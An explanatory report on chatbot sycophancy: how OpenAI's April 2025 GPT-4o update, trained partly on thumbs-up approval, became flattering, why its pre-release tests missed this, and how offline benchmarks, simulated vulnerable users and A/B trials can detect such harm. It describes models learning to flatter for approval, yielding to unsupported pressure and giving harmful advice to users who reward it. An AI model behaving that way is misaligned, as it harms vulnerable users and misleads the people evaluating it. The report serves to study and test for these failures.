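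The sycophancy may have had other causes. OpenAI had seen ChatGPT's memory feature make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, Aidan McLaughlin, who designs models at OpenAI, wrote that the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects.

The thumbs reward also can't explain all of GPT-4o's sycophancy. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as complaining that "the last couple of" updates had made the model too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that these included the March update, known internally as GG, which OpenAI restored. OpenAI didn't go back further because it wanted to keep GG's gains in maths, science and coding. OpenAI says it added the thumbs reward in April, so GG's sycophancy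 must have had another cause.

That source may have been an older approval signal. ChatGPT showed users pairs of replies millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on their choices, a method staff called "local user preference optimization". This account comes from unnamed people involved in the training, in a Wall Street Journal story reposted by Low (2025), *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*. They said early versions trained heavily on such choices showed little improvement in science or reasoning but did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where visitors compare two models' replies and choose the one they prefer. Some employees had warned that overusing these signals could make the model unsafe.

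OpenAI has published no experiment that isolates the effect of the thumbs reward. It could have retrained the April model without that reward and compared the two, much as Meta did when it varied only the weight on hearts. Later accounts often overlook this gap. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), a study of how sycophantic chatbots mislead novices, says that OpenAI attributed the problem to the thumbs reward, although OpenAI had named it as one example among several changes. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that teams inside the company blamed the problem on too much weight being given to exchanges that users liked, but the data behind that finding aren't public. The thumbs reward probably contributed, given what other studies have found about approval, but nobody outside OpenAI can say how much.

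### What each test found

OpenAI's engineers had built many candidate versions and kept the few that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. The one they released was known internally as HH, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

| Test | What it covered | Result for HH |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | maths, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness | generally good |
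| Safety evaluations | mainly harm by malicious users; also answers about subjects such as suicide and health | among the best candidates |
| Expert "vibe checks" | how the model felt to experienced staff in conversation | some said it felt slightly off |
| A/B test | thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage among a small number of users | users liked it |

None of these tests specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, already prohibited flattering users, as Fortune noted at the time. OpenAI researchers were studying emotional reliance and the mirroring of users, but their work wasn't yet part of the release process. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022. The safety evaluations couldn't fill the gap, because most of them tested whether the model would help people with bad intentions, not whether it would overpraise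 a well-meaning user's business plan.

The A/B test had a different weakness, which was that OpenAI had added a reward for thumbs-up ratings and then used those ratings to decide whether the new model was better. A model that had learned to win approval by flattering people would do well on that measure because of the flattery. Usage might not have exposed the problem either, since people in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues were more inclined to return to a flattering adviser. Flattery could raise all three measures, so they were not the separate evidence in HH's favour that they seemed to be.

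The experts came closest to catching the problem, though accounts differ on how clearly they named it. OpenAI says that its hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. A member of that team said that HH was too eager to validate users and keep conversations going. Both accounts could be true if the team discussed the problem without recording it as a formal test result. But the employees' account implies that OpenAI went ahead after staff had identified the fault, rather than overlooking a vague unease, as its own account suggests.

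### Why the favourable results won

OpenAI describes the decision to release the update as a choice between good test results and the subjective impressions of a few experts, who thought the model felt wrong. Withholding it would have meant overruling every quantitative measure. OpenAI released it because users who had tried the model liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

By April 2025, the share of people returning to ChatGPT daily or weekly had become an important measure of success at OpenAI. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told the Times on the record that the company had hired an audience measurement firm in early 2023 to track usage, which was controversial internally. Four unnamed employees said that A/B testers were more likely to come back daily to HH. If they are right, the version the experts objected to did well on a measure the company was trying to raise. OpenAI's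 published account lists "usage patterns" among its A/B measures but gives no return rates.

The public reaction doesn't prove that the A/B test misjudged what most users would like. Hill and Valentino-DeVries attribute the complaints to OpenAI's most vocal users, who may not have been typical. OpenAI hasn't published its user ratings from that weekend, so the average user may well have kept approving of HH. If so, the test measured approval accurately, and OpenAI's mistake was to treat approval as enough reason to release HH.

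### Did the update harm anyone?

The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. These cases are a serious reason to investigate GPT-4o, but they don't establish what the April update caused.

One reason is that HH was the default for about five days, while some of the crises lasted for weeks or months. In March, Altman and other leaders had begun receiving emails from people who believed that ChatGPT was explaining the mysteries of the universe to them. Adam Raine, a Californian teenager whose parents are suing OpenAI over his suicide, also began discussing suicide with the chatbot that month. If sycophancy contributed to these cases, much of it came from versions that OpenAI used before HH or restored afterwards.

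Like the press reports that Anderson and colleagues describe, these cases lack a comparison group, so they can't show who would have become ill anyway. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which the Times put at 560,000 people. That figure indicates how many people might be at risk, but it doesn't measure how many of them ChatGPT made worse. According to the Journal story that Low reposted, OpenAI and some others say it remains unclear how much AI contributes to such crises. Altman has still said that people in a fragile psychiatric state can get worse while using a model like GPT-4o.

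The episode is good evidence that a set of training changes, including a new reward based on user approval, altered how a chatbot behaved. It provides little evidence about whether the new behaviour affected users' wellbeing. OpenAI ran an A/B test with randomly assigned users, but it doesn't report asking any of them how they were doing.

### Promises and targets

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch, even when A/B results looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and, in some cases, to let volunteers try updates early. OpenAI had already said it would revise its use of feedback "to heavily weight long-term user satisfaction".

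OpenAI reported progress in reducing sycophancy when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. In October it updated the model with help from more than 170 mental health experts and introduced a test for emotional reliance. According to the company's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, this work reduced replies that fell short of OpenAI's standards by 65 to 80%. OpenAI set those standards itself, and the figure measures replies rather than users' health.

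For the next version, GPT-5.1, OpenAI used A/B testing to estimate how often the model gave undesired replies in sensitive situations, which the April test hadn't measured. OpenAI released the faster version of GPT-5.1 even though it did slightly worse than the October model on offline tests of mental health and emotional reliance. Those tests used deliberately difficult conversations, and a slight decline on them doesn't necessarily justify stopping a launch, but the release shows that a company can measure a problem and still accept some of it.

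Return rates remained a goal. In August, OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) said that the company cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether users had done what they came to do, but that it also tracked whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT was useful. In October, Turley declared a "Code Orange" over competition and told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

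On 1 December, Altman sent staff a "code red" memo that called for improving ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". These signals included one-click feedback from users, according to the Journal article *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025). The article reports that Altman thought the company had dealt with the worst effects of training on these signals and could now benefit from the training's effect on engagement. An unnamed person who had worked on GPT-4o described the earlier rise in daily users as a "wow" bump. A spokeswoman said OpenAI balanced user feedback with expert review and extensive testing. The company also said it had adjusted its training to stop feedback from becoming too influential.

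The memo doesn't show that OpenAI repeated its mistake, because better use of a signal could mean either giving it more weight or filtering out ratings that reward flattery. Outsiders can't tell which OpenAI did without knowing how it weighted the signal.

### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

OpenAI first tried to retire GPT-4o in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Many users found the new model cold, and within days Altman restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. In October, according to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbot interfaces, he promised a version of ChatGPT with a personality closer to what people had liked about GPT-4o.

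In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o for good on 13 February. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) estimates that this was about 100,000 people. More than 20,000 people signed petitions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*. One man said that GPT-4o had talked him out of suicide. According to a Journal report cited by The Decoder, OpenAI officials said in internal meetings that they found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain.

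These protests complicate OpenAI's first explanation, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Many of the protesters had used GPT-4o for months and still wanted it, so their views would have counted in the model's favour even under a reward for long-term satisfaction. Some of them may have been right about what was good for them, or they may have been describing an attachment that did little for their wellbeing, like the one Kirk and colleagues produced with warmer chatbots. The protests don't show which, and people whom the model had harmed were less likely to sign a petition to keep it.

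Legal action may produce better evidence. By February 2026 a Californian judge had ruled that 13 cases against OpenAI should proceed together. On 12 June, 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed the company for records on sycophancy and user retention, among other subjects, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026). Eight states sued on 14 October, alleging that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging in ways that can reinforce dangerous beliefs. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) notes that no court has established these allegations. According to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026), a spokesman told The Verge that OpenAI had introduced protections for younger users and would keep improving its safeguards. If the subpoenaed records include HH's reward weights and A/B results, they could show how much the thumbs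 reward contributed and how much the return rate rose.

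## Tests that need no users

OpenAI released its April 2025 update after a round of tests that didn't measure sycophancy. Developers can test for sycophancy and several related faults before any user sees a new version. These offline evaluations are fairly cheap to run, and they can cover situations too dangerous to test on people. They can show whether a new version behaves in ways we have other reasons to worry about, but they can't measure wellbeing, because nobody is using the product.

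### Checking the reward before training

The earliest test examines the reward model before it influences the chatbot. A developer generates many replies to each prompt, selects the one the reward model scores highest, and checks whether the selected replies are worse than the replies as a whole. Researchers call this selection method best-of-N sampling, where N is the number of replies per prompt. A larger N simulates stronger optimisation.

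Suppose half of the replies are flattering, and the reward model scores them half a standard deviation higher than the candid ones on average. If scores within each group follow a bell curve, the top-scoring reply is flattering 57% of the time when N is 2 and about 74% when N is 32, so the preference is easier to detect in a larger pool.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues audited one of Anthropic's preference models, a type of reward model that learns from choices between replies. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 3,600 conversations in which the next reply might confirm a dubious belief or make a personal decision for the user. The researchers kept the 360 that most readily produced such replies from a smaller Claude model instructed to behave badly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each, and Opus judged which were disempowering. For comparison, they also selected replies with two artificial reward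 models, one that always favoured disempowering replies and one that always avoided them.

With the real preference model, the share of disempowering replies stayed close to where it had started as N grew. That is better than one would expect from Claude's thumbs-up data, in which users approved of risky conversations more often than average. That pattern held in every subject area, so topic probably doesn't explain it. But the flat result also means that this reward provides little incentive to reduce disempowering behaviour.

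Even with a flat average, the model could favour the worse reply on some prompts if it favours the better one on others. The grading was also noisy. Opus sometimes gave different labels to replies that seemed equivalent, or to identical advice because one version added a phrase like "but you know best". It also counted a direct answer to a moral question as disempowering, though some people reasonably want one.

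The audit covers only replies the current chatbot writes, but training can gradually lead to replies it would almost never write today. The audit also tested a model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, so its results can't be assumed to hold for a reward based on thumbs-up ratings. A company planning to add such a reward should audit the weighted total it will train on, because training will favour the replies with the highest total.

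### Forecasting approval

Meta's heart predictor can also serve as a test, because its average score on a fixed set of prompts forecasts how many hearts real users will leave. Its scores had a 0.95 correlation with live results across only ten versions of the chatbot, but even with so few, the true correlation is probably between 0.80 and 0.99.

Han and colleagues suggest using the forecast to block releases that users would like less. They add that it needs to be used with separate checks on helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety, because on its own it would give too much weight to a positive tone.

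However accurate the forecast, it reveals nothing about wellbeing unless we already know how approval and wellbeing are related. If a score has correlation a with hearts, and hearts have correlation b with wellbeing, the correlation between the score and wellbeing must lie in this range:

ab ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

Suppose more flattering versions get more hearts but serve people worse, so that b is −0.5. With a at 0.95, the score's correlation with wellbeing is between −0.75 and −0.20, and a company that released the highest-scoring version would tend to pick a harmful one. If b is +0.5, the correlation is between 0.20 and 0.75, and the same score is a reasonable guide to wellbeing. The predictor forecasts hearts equally well in both cases, so the company can't tell from its accuracy which case it is in.

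The forecast may also become less accurate once a company trains a chatbot on it. None of the ten versions had been trained on hearts. A chatbot that has been can learn to write replies that raise predicted hearts more than they please people, as Meta's did when it added needless goodbyes. The predictor may be more useful as an alarm. If predicted hearts rise while helpfulness falls, someone should read the replies before release.

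### Separating warranted from unwarranted agreement

A developer can test for flattery directly by giving each version of a model the same messages and grading the replies. Bhattacharjee and colleagues built SycoDrift for this purpose. It contains 3,298 messages from 953 fictional users, written to draw agreement from the model. The messages vary in subject, stakes, how open the user seems to disagreement, and the user's tactic, such as flattery, hostility or emotional pressure.

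Each message contains a claim labelled in advance as false, disputed or impossible to verify. The researchers' automated grader rates how far the reply agrees with the claim, then checks that rating against the label. If a user writes that her sister hasn't rung for a week and so must hate her, a sympathetic reply would pass if it mentioned other explanations but fail if it agreed.

The grader's 92% agreement with human judges was measured on examples that the researchers had labelled themselves. On 99 new examples, it matched the verdict of five experts 92.9% of the time. Errors at this rate matter less when a developer is comparing two versions of a chatbot on the same messages than when they are estimating how often a chatbot flatters people.

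With no information about the user, the 14 models in the study agreed when they shouldn't have in 0.2% to 48% of replies. The average was 34% when the user seemed closed to disagreement and 14% when the user seemed open to it. Besides the one-paragraph profiles, the researchers tried other kinds of context, including conversations of 32,000 tokens (words or fragments of words).

| What the model saw before the message | Change in unwarranted agreement |
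|---|---|
| The user's profile | +7.0 points |
| The user's profile, then a long personal conversation with that user | +3.5 points |
| The user's profile, then a long exchange about maths, science and coding | +2.4 points |
| A long personal conversation without a profile | +1.7 to +2.6 points |
| Someone else's profile | little change |
| A long exchange about maths, science and coding without a profile | −1.5 points |

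Personal conversation could make a model too agreeable even when it came from a different fictional user, so the effect doesn't require accurate information about the person. A profile had the largest effect when it came directly before the message. Many products insert saved details about a user in a similar way, so a company that tests its chatbot with an empty memory may underestimate how much it flatters regular users.

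The set is less suited to finding out which tactics work on a model. Two automated judges who weren't shown the labels agreed that the intended tactic was dominant in only 23% of messages. SycoDrift grades a single reply to a prepared message, so it can't show what happens after the user answers.

### Stubbornness as a side effect

A chatbot that disputed everything would get a perfect score for avoiding unwarranted agreement. A developer therefore also has to count unwarranted challenges and check that the chatbot still changes its answer when it should, such as when a user points out that its health advice overlooks her medication.

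*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou et al., 2026) introduces a two-turn test that separates good changes of answer from bad ones. When a model's first answer is right, the user suggests a wrong one without giving a reason and asks if the model is sure. Switching to the wrong answer counts as unsupported yielding. When the first answer is wrong, the model receives a note containing evidence for the right one, and switching to the right answer counts as rational updating.

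The researchers trained four small open models to resist unsupported pressure. On a set of fact-checking questions, one Llama model gave in 32.9 percentage points less often after the training. But it became 53.7 points less likely to correct a mistake when shown good evidence. The drop was 48.9 points when the user presented the evidence as their own view.

Three of the models learned to resist pressure on all four sets of questions, but in nine of those twelve cases they got worse at updating, sometimes by only one to three points. The fourth model, Qwen3, was the most resistant before training and yielded more afterwards. Rewarding resistance and updating together reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

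The trade-off isn't inevitable. On questions about obscure people and works, the same Llama model backed down 41.9 points less often and updated about ten points more often. Larger commercial models may do better. A test that counts only how often a chatbot backs down would have scored both results as successes.

### Harmful models that pass standard tests

Public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity largely failed to detect the harm that Williams and colleagues produced by training models on simulated users' approval. The trained models often scored about the same as the original model even when every simulated user had rewarded harmful replies, and any difference in scores disappeared when only 2% of users had done so. The benchmark prompts probably lacked the cues that triggered the harmful behaviour in training.

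Adding ordinary safety examples to the training made the benchmarks more misleading. Scores improved, but the therapy chatbot remained about as harmful to the users who rewarded bad advice.

The researchers tested several versions of a filter, another safeguard that only partly worked. They gave GPT-4o mini a simple instruction to identify harmful conversations, a set of written principles, or a five-point scale with a low threshold for removal. They also tried keeping the rejected conversations as examples of what to avoid. No method was clearly best, and using methods together didn't always combine their benefits.

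In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed much of the problematic material, but the chatbots still learned harmful behaviour from borderline conversations it let through. In the booking and risky-step settings, the filter often missed the problem.

A language model grader could detect the more blatant behaviour by reading replies to the kinds of prompt used in training. Outside auditors usually don't have those prompts, so the developer has to run this check. A simple addition would be pairs of messages that differ only in whether the user sounds self-reliant or dependent on the chatbot. Good advice can differ between two people, so the grader should look for harmful advice given in reply to only one message in a pair.

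### Simulated conversations with vulnerable users

Some harms, such as growing dependence, may appear only after several exchanges, so researchers also have language models play vulnerable users in longer conversations. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) created 30 such users by pairing each of five psychological vulnerabilities with each of six things a person might want from the conversation. One user might be prone to psychosis and want a belief confirmed, while another might fear abandonment and want the chatbot as a constant companion.

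Each simulated user had three conversations with each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810 conversations of up to ten exchanges each. Another language model scored the replies from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful). Scores were highest for users with signs of psychosis or mania and lowest for those with obsessive-compulsive disorder. They were also high when users sought emotional dependence, glorified extreme mental states or wanted help with something risky. Psychologically healthy simulated users who wanted the same things received less concerning replies.

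Concern scores rose as conversations went on. Some of that rise may come from the design, because the simulated user was set up to provoke a failure and could stop once it had. A second experiment gives better evidence that earlier replies affect later ones. The researchers took conversations in which a reply had scored at least 7, replaced the first such reply with a safer one, and let both versions continue. Over the next five exchanges, the chatbot's replies scored about 0.4 points lower in the version with the safer reply.

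Scores varied widely between companies, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 scoring lowest and Grok 4 highest. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, except for Grok. All nine chatbots date from 2025 or earlier, so the ranking is a poor guide to current products. The researchers tested the models directly, without the memory and safety features that companies add to their apps.

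Clinicians partly checked the scoring. Across 488 ratings by 27 clinicians, the correlation between a clinician and the automated judge was 0.49, compared with 0.41 between two clinicians rating the same reply. The judge was therefore about as reliable as one clinician, but clinicians disagreed a lot about what counts as concerning. Microsoft AI funded this part of the study and employs one of its lead researchers.

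Other tests have similar limits. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) uses 30 fictional users based on 40 documented cases of delusion or distress. Its automated judges agreed well with people about safety but only moderately about empathy, so its findings on empathy are less reliable. *SimAI* (2026) simulates long conversations with 42 vulnerable users, and notes that its safety estimates depend on how clinically realistic those users are. Both tests measure what a chatbot writes, so they can't show whether a real person would get worse.

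### How simulated users differ from real ones

It is hard to judge from transcripts whether the simulated users are realistic. The clinicians in the study by Weilnhammer and colleagues rated 80% of the exchanges they read as plausible or genuine. But *VERA-MH* (2026), which describes another mental health test for chatbots, notes that clinicians may be comparing such conversations with talk therapy, whereas people tend to be more direct with a chatbot. It also warns that simulated patients may reproduce stereotypes.

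A better check is to compare simulated users with real ones in the same situation. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) did this with 451 people and 31 language models acting as users, on tasks a chatbot had to complete for them. The simulated users were too cooperative, rarely showed realistic frustration and gave more positive feedback. As a result, the chatbot succeeded more often with them than with people. A developer who used such simulators to estimate approval would overestimate it.

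In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, Huang (2026) examined a situation closer to sycophancy. He took real ChatGPT conversations in which the chatbot had clearly challenged or endorsed the user's view, and had language models write the user's next message. Among people who replied, 20.5% pushed back after a challenge and 8.2% after an endorsement. The main simulator, a GPT model, produced pushback 27.1% of the time after either.

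The simulator seemed to respond more to whether the chatbot was right than to whether it agreed. When the chatbot endorsed a claim that an automated judge considered wrong, the simulator objected 58% of the time, compared with 12% for real users, so it often argued against the belief it was supposed to hold. In tests of delusion, a simulated user who spots the chatbot's mistakes could interrupt a run of flattery that a real user would have welcomed.

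The problem varied between simulators. Two Claude models differed in their reactions to challenges and endorsements about as much as real users did, but they pushed back far too often overall. Huang used language models to label the messages, and the chatbot's replies weren't randomised, so the exact figures are uncertain. Even so, simulators that are too easily pleased could exaggerate approval, and those that correct the chatbot could understate harm. Developers should therefore check each simulator against real conversations before relying on it.

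### Re-ranking a logged feed

The simplest offline test for a feed is to re-rank the posts from past visits. If the platform has stored the candidate posts and their predicted probabilities, a developer can recalculate every score with new weights and see which posts would have come first. The example below compares reply weights of 5 and 1, using made-up probabilities and X's August weight of 0.5 for a like.

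| Post | P(like) | P(reply) | Hostile? | Score, replies at 5 | Score, replies at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political jibe | 0.04 | 0.020 | yes | 0.120 | 0.040 |
| Angry thread | 0.03 | 0.015 | yes | 0.090 | 0.030 |
| Friend's photo | 0.12 | 0.004 | no | 0.080 | 0.064 |
| Recipe | 0.10 | 0.002 | no | 0.060 | 0.052 |

The two hostile posts take the top two places with a weight of 5 on replies, but the photo and the recipe replace them when the weight is 1. Repeating this for a million logged visits would show how much hostile material the new weights remove, and for which users. The calculation can give the exact order of posts if the log includes every candidate, but labelling posts as hostile requires a classifier, which will make mistakes.

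The log can't directly show how people would have reacted to the new order. Nobody knows whether this user would have enjoyed the recipe, because the old ranking put it last. If the old system included some randomness, a developer can estimate reactions by giving more weight to the logged cases that the new system would have produced more often:

estimated rate = average of (new chance of showing the post ÷ old chance) × reaction

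Suppose the old system put a certain post first in 1% of visits and the new one would do so in 50%. Each logged visit with that post first then counts 50 times. Out of 10,000 visits, the post came first in about 100. If five of those users pressed "not interested", the estimated rate under the new system is 50 × 5 ÷ 10,000, or 2.5% of all visits. One more press would raise it to 3%. Estimates become unstable when the new ranking differs greatly from the old one, and the method fails for posts that the old system never put in that position.

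Even good estimates of clicks and complaints leave out slower changes. Users may stay longer, follow different accounts or stop visiting, and people who write posts may adapt to the new weights. The predicted probabilities come from behaviour under the old ranking, and will shift once the system learns from behaviour under the new one. Logs also don't record mood or sleep, so researchers can't use them to tell whether a less hostile feed would do anyone good.

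### Testing several weights

Most tests compare an old version with a new one, which can show a change but not how the harm depends on the weight given to user feedback. In Meta's experiment, most of the rise in unsafe replies and goodbyes came with the first small weight on hearts, while most of the loss of helpfulness came at higher weights. A company that had tested only weights of 0 and 0.3 might have assumed that a weight of 0.1 would bring a third of each problem.

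A developer considering a new approval reward could combine the tests in this way:

1. Audit the combined reward at each proposed weight, using best-of-N sampling, and drop any weight that clearly favours harmful replies.
2. Train versions at weights of, say, 0, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, keeping everything else the same. Train each version at least twice with different random starting points, to see how much the results vary by chance.
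3. Give every version the same messages, with and without a user profile. Measure unwarranted agreement, unwarranted challenges, yielding to pressure and updating on evidence.
4. Run long conversations with simulated users that the developer has checked against real ones. Because conversations drift apart as they go on, also give every version some identical, prewritten conversations to continue.
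5. Plot each measure against the weight, with separate lines for vulnerable users.

Training takes most of the computing. Each of Meta's runs took 256 high-end processors one to two days, so ten runs would take the same processors ten to twenty days. A developer could first use a smaller model to find which weights are worth testing at full size.

Results for vulnerable users should be reported separately because these users are too rare to noticeably affect an average. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), OpenAI found signs of heightened emotional attachment in about 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users, so a random sample of 10,000 users would include about 15 of them. To detect a rise in unwarranted agreement from 10% to 12%, a developer needs roughly 3,800 separate messages per version, assuming the usual 5% significance threshold and an 80% chance of finding a real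 effect. The developer therefore needs thousands of messages for the vulnerable group alone.

Here are some invented results for a chatbot where 2% of users are vulnerable.

| Measure | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.2 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unwarranted agreement, most users | 10% | 10% | 10% | 11% |
| Unwarranted agreement, vulnerable users | 10% | 14% | 25% | 40% |
| Unwarranted agreement, all users | 10.0% | 10.1% | 10.3% | 11.6% |
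| Correct updating on evidence | 80% | 80% | 79% | 78% |

At a weight of 0.2, the overall rate has risen by only 0.3 points, which most companies would ignore, but the rate among vulnerable users has more than doubled. The developer should decide what increase is acceptable in each group before seeing the results, since a small rise is easy to excuse in a version that users like. It should also keep some of the test messages away from everyone who tunes the model, because the score becomes another proxy once a team starts adjusting the chatbot to do better on messages it knows.

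## Tests with real users

A developer that wants to know whether new weights affect wellbeing has to try them on people. Large platforms can do this. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports that platforms with over 10 million monthly users each run between 10,000 and more than 100,000 experiments a year. Most of these experiments last two weeks or less, and they typically measure clicks, likes, comments and return visits. The paper draws on a one-day workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities.

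### When the outcome is the optimised signal

A company might add a reward for thumbs-up ratings to its chatbot's training, give the new version to 1% of users for a week, and compare their ratings with a control group's. This A/B test can show whether the training raised real users' ratings, which a reward model can only predict. It can also expose crashes, slow replies and anything else that users immediately dislike. Lower ratings for the new version would be a clear sign that something had gone wrong.

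A rise in the thumbs-up rate is hard to interpret, as OpenAI found in April 2025. Clearer explanations and flattery could each raise the rate from 5.0% to 5.5%, and the test result would be the same. A test can detect a harm only if users notice it, dislike it and react before the test ends.

### Asking both groups how they are

To measure wellbeing, the company has to ask both groups the same questions on the same dates. It could use a standard scale before the change, then again four weeks and three months after it. It should choose its main outcome in advance, so that it can't pick out a chance result later.

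It should also send the questions by email rather than inside the app. Sigerson and colleagues warn that short experiments over-represent very active users and can miss people who don't open the app during the test. A survey inside the app would miss people who had stopped using it because it made them miserable.

The timing of follow-ups matters because some effects build slowly. According to workshop participants, the effect of a ranking change on a social media platform's daily users takes about a month to reach half its final size. If it follows an exponential curve, 15% of the effect is visible after a week, 28% after two weeks and 88% after three months. Effects on wellbeing may follow a different schedule. A hostile post can make someone angry within seconds, but a neglected friendship may take a year to lapse, so a single follow-up isn't enough.

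Non-response can make a change look beneficial when it has no effect. Suppose 20% of each group are heavy users, who average 50 on the 100-point WHO-5 scale, and the rest are lighter users, who average 70. The new weights change nobody's wellbeing, so the true average is 66 in both groups. Half of all users with the old weights answer the survey, but with the new weights, half of the lighter users and only a quarter of the heavy users do. The survey average is then 66 with the old weights and about 68 with the new ones.

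The company can correct this by counting each answer once for every person it represents, which means twice where half replied and four times where a quarter did. The second average then returns to 66. This fails if the heavy users who stopped answering are the ones the new weights made unhappy, because the remaining heavy users don't represent them. The company could pay a random sample of non-respondents to answer and check whether they differ from the people who replied. It could also recalculate the result under pessimistic assumptions about the missing answers.

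### How many answers a test needs

The required sample size depends on the smallest effect that the company wants to detect. For a difference of d standard deviations between two equal groups, the number of people needed in each group is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance threshold, and the 0.84 from requiring an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, known as 80% power. For a harm that affects a share p₁ of people with the old weights and p₂ with the new ones, the formula is:

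n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

| Effect to detect | Answers needed in each group |
|---|---|
| Average wellbeing differs by 0.10 standard deviations | 1,600 |
| Average wellbeing differs by 0.05 standard deviations | 6,300 |
| Average wellbeing differs by 0.02 standard deviations | 39,000 |
| A rare harm rises from 0.10% to 0.20% | 23,500 |
| A rare harm rises from 0.10% to 0.15% | 78,000 |

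Detecting an effect half as large takes a sample four times as big. The sample sizes are for completed answers, so if one person in ten replies, the company has to invite 63,000 people per group to detect a difference of 0.05 and 780,000 to detect the smaller rise in a rare harm. A platform with hundreds of millions of users can invite that many people, but a start-up probably can't.

A small pre-release test can miss effects that would matter after launch. With 1,000 answers per group, the smallest average difference it can reliably detect is about 0.125 standard deviations, roughly twice the benefit of leaving Facebook in the 2020 trial. If a new version raises the rate of a harm from 0.10% to 0.15% of users, the expected count in a test of that size is one case with the old version and one or two with the new one. Even with 10,000 people per group, the expected counts are 10 and 15, and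 the test has only about a one in six chance of detecting the difference. Across 100 million users, the same rise would mean 50,000 extra cases. A company that finds "no significant harm" in a small test should publish the range of effects it couldn't rule out.

The company can estimate the effect more precisely with the same number of people by also asking about wellbeing before the test begins. If scores before and after the test have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the earlier score roughly halves the required sample, from 6,300 to 3,200.

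Knowing which users to study can help even more. Suppose new weights lower wellbeing by half a standard deviation in 2% of users and don't affect anyone else. The average falls by only 0.01 standard deviations, and detecting that takes about 157,000 answers per group. If the company can identify the vulnerable users, it needs only about 63 of them in each group. It has to identify them from information recorded before the test, because the new weights may change who appears vulnerable. Automated scans of conversations have a similar problem, because a friendlier chatbot might lead more people to mention their distress without making anyone more distressed.

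### When to stop a test early

A company that checks its results repeatedly and stops at the first significant one will raise too many false alarms. If the new weights have no effect, five evenly spaced checks at the 5% threshold give about a 14% chance of a false alarm, and ten give about 19%. The company can keep the overall chance at 5% by using a stricter threshold at each check, about 1.6% if there are five.

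When participants might get hurt, it makes sense to require less evidence to stop a test than to declare the new weights safe. For rare events, the company can simply count cases. If the weights make no difference and the groups are the same size, each case is equally likely to occur in either group. The company might decide in advance to stop if at least 15 of the first 20 cases occur in the group with the new weights, which would happen by chance about 2% of the time.

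This rule would stop the test about 62% of the time if the new weights tripled the risk, but only 13% of the time if they raised it by half. So it gives participants some protection against a large harm, but a smaller one will usually go undetected until the full sample is in. The people who decide what counts as a case shouldn't know which version each participant was using.

A rule that stops a test whenever engagement falls can end a trial of something users would have come to value.

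### Short and long results that disagreed

Several companies have found that a change looked worse or better in the first weeks than it did later. Sigerson and colleagues collected these examples. One of them, Facebook's removal of quality signals, became public through leaked internal documents.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sent only its most relevant notifications | time spent fell | after a year, time spent was higher than in the control group |
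| Facebook removed some quality signals, including penalties for clickbait | after a month, people saw about 0.4% more posts | after two years, these users were less active |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" or tabloid-style videos lower | after three weeks, watch time was 0.5% lower | after three months, watch time was higher than in the comparison group |
| Bing deliberately gave worse search results | people put more effort into refining their searches | they came back less often |

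In the notifications case, Facebook's analysts kept the test running because they expected happier users to eventually use the app more. In their account, quoted in the blog post *Analytics at Meta* (2023), usage gradually rose again over the year. Satisfaction seems to have predicted long-term use better than the early usage figures did.

Google researchers Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) found a way to measure slow changes in users. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, they examined whether seeing poor advertisements teaches people to ignore good ones. They showed two groups different advertisements for months, then gave both the same version. Any remaining difference in how often people clicked had to come from what they had learned earlier.

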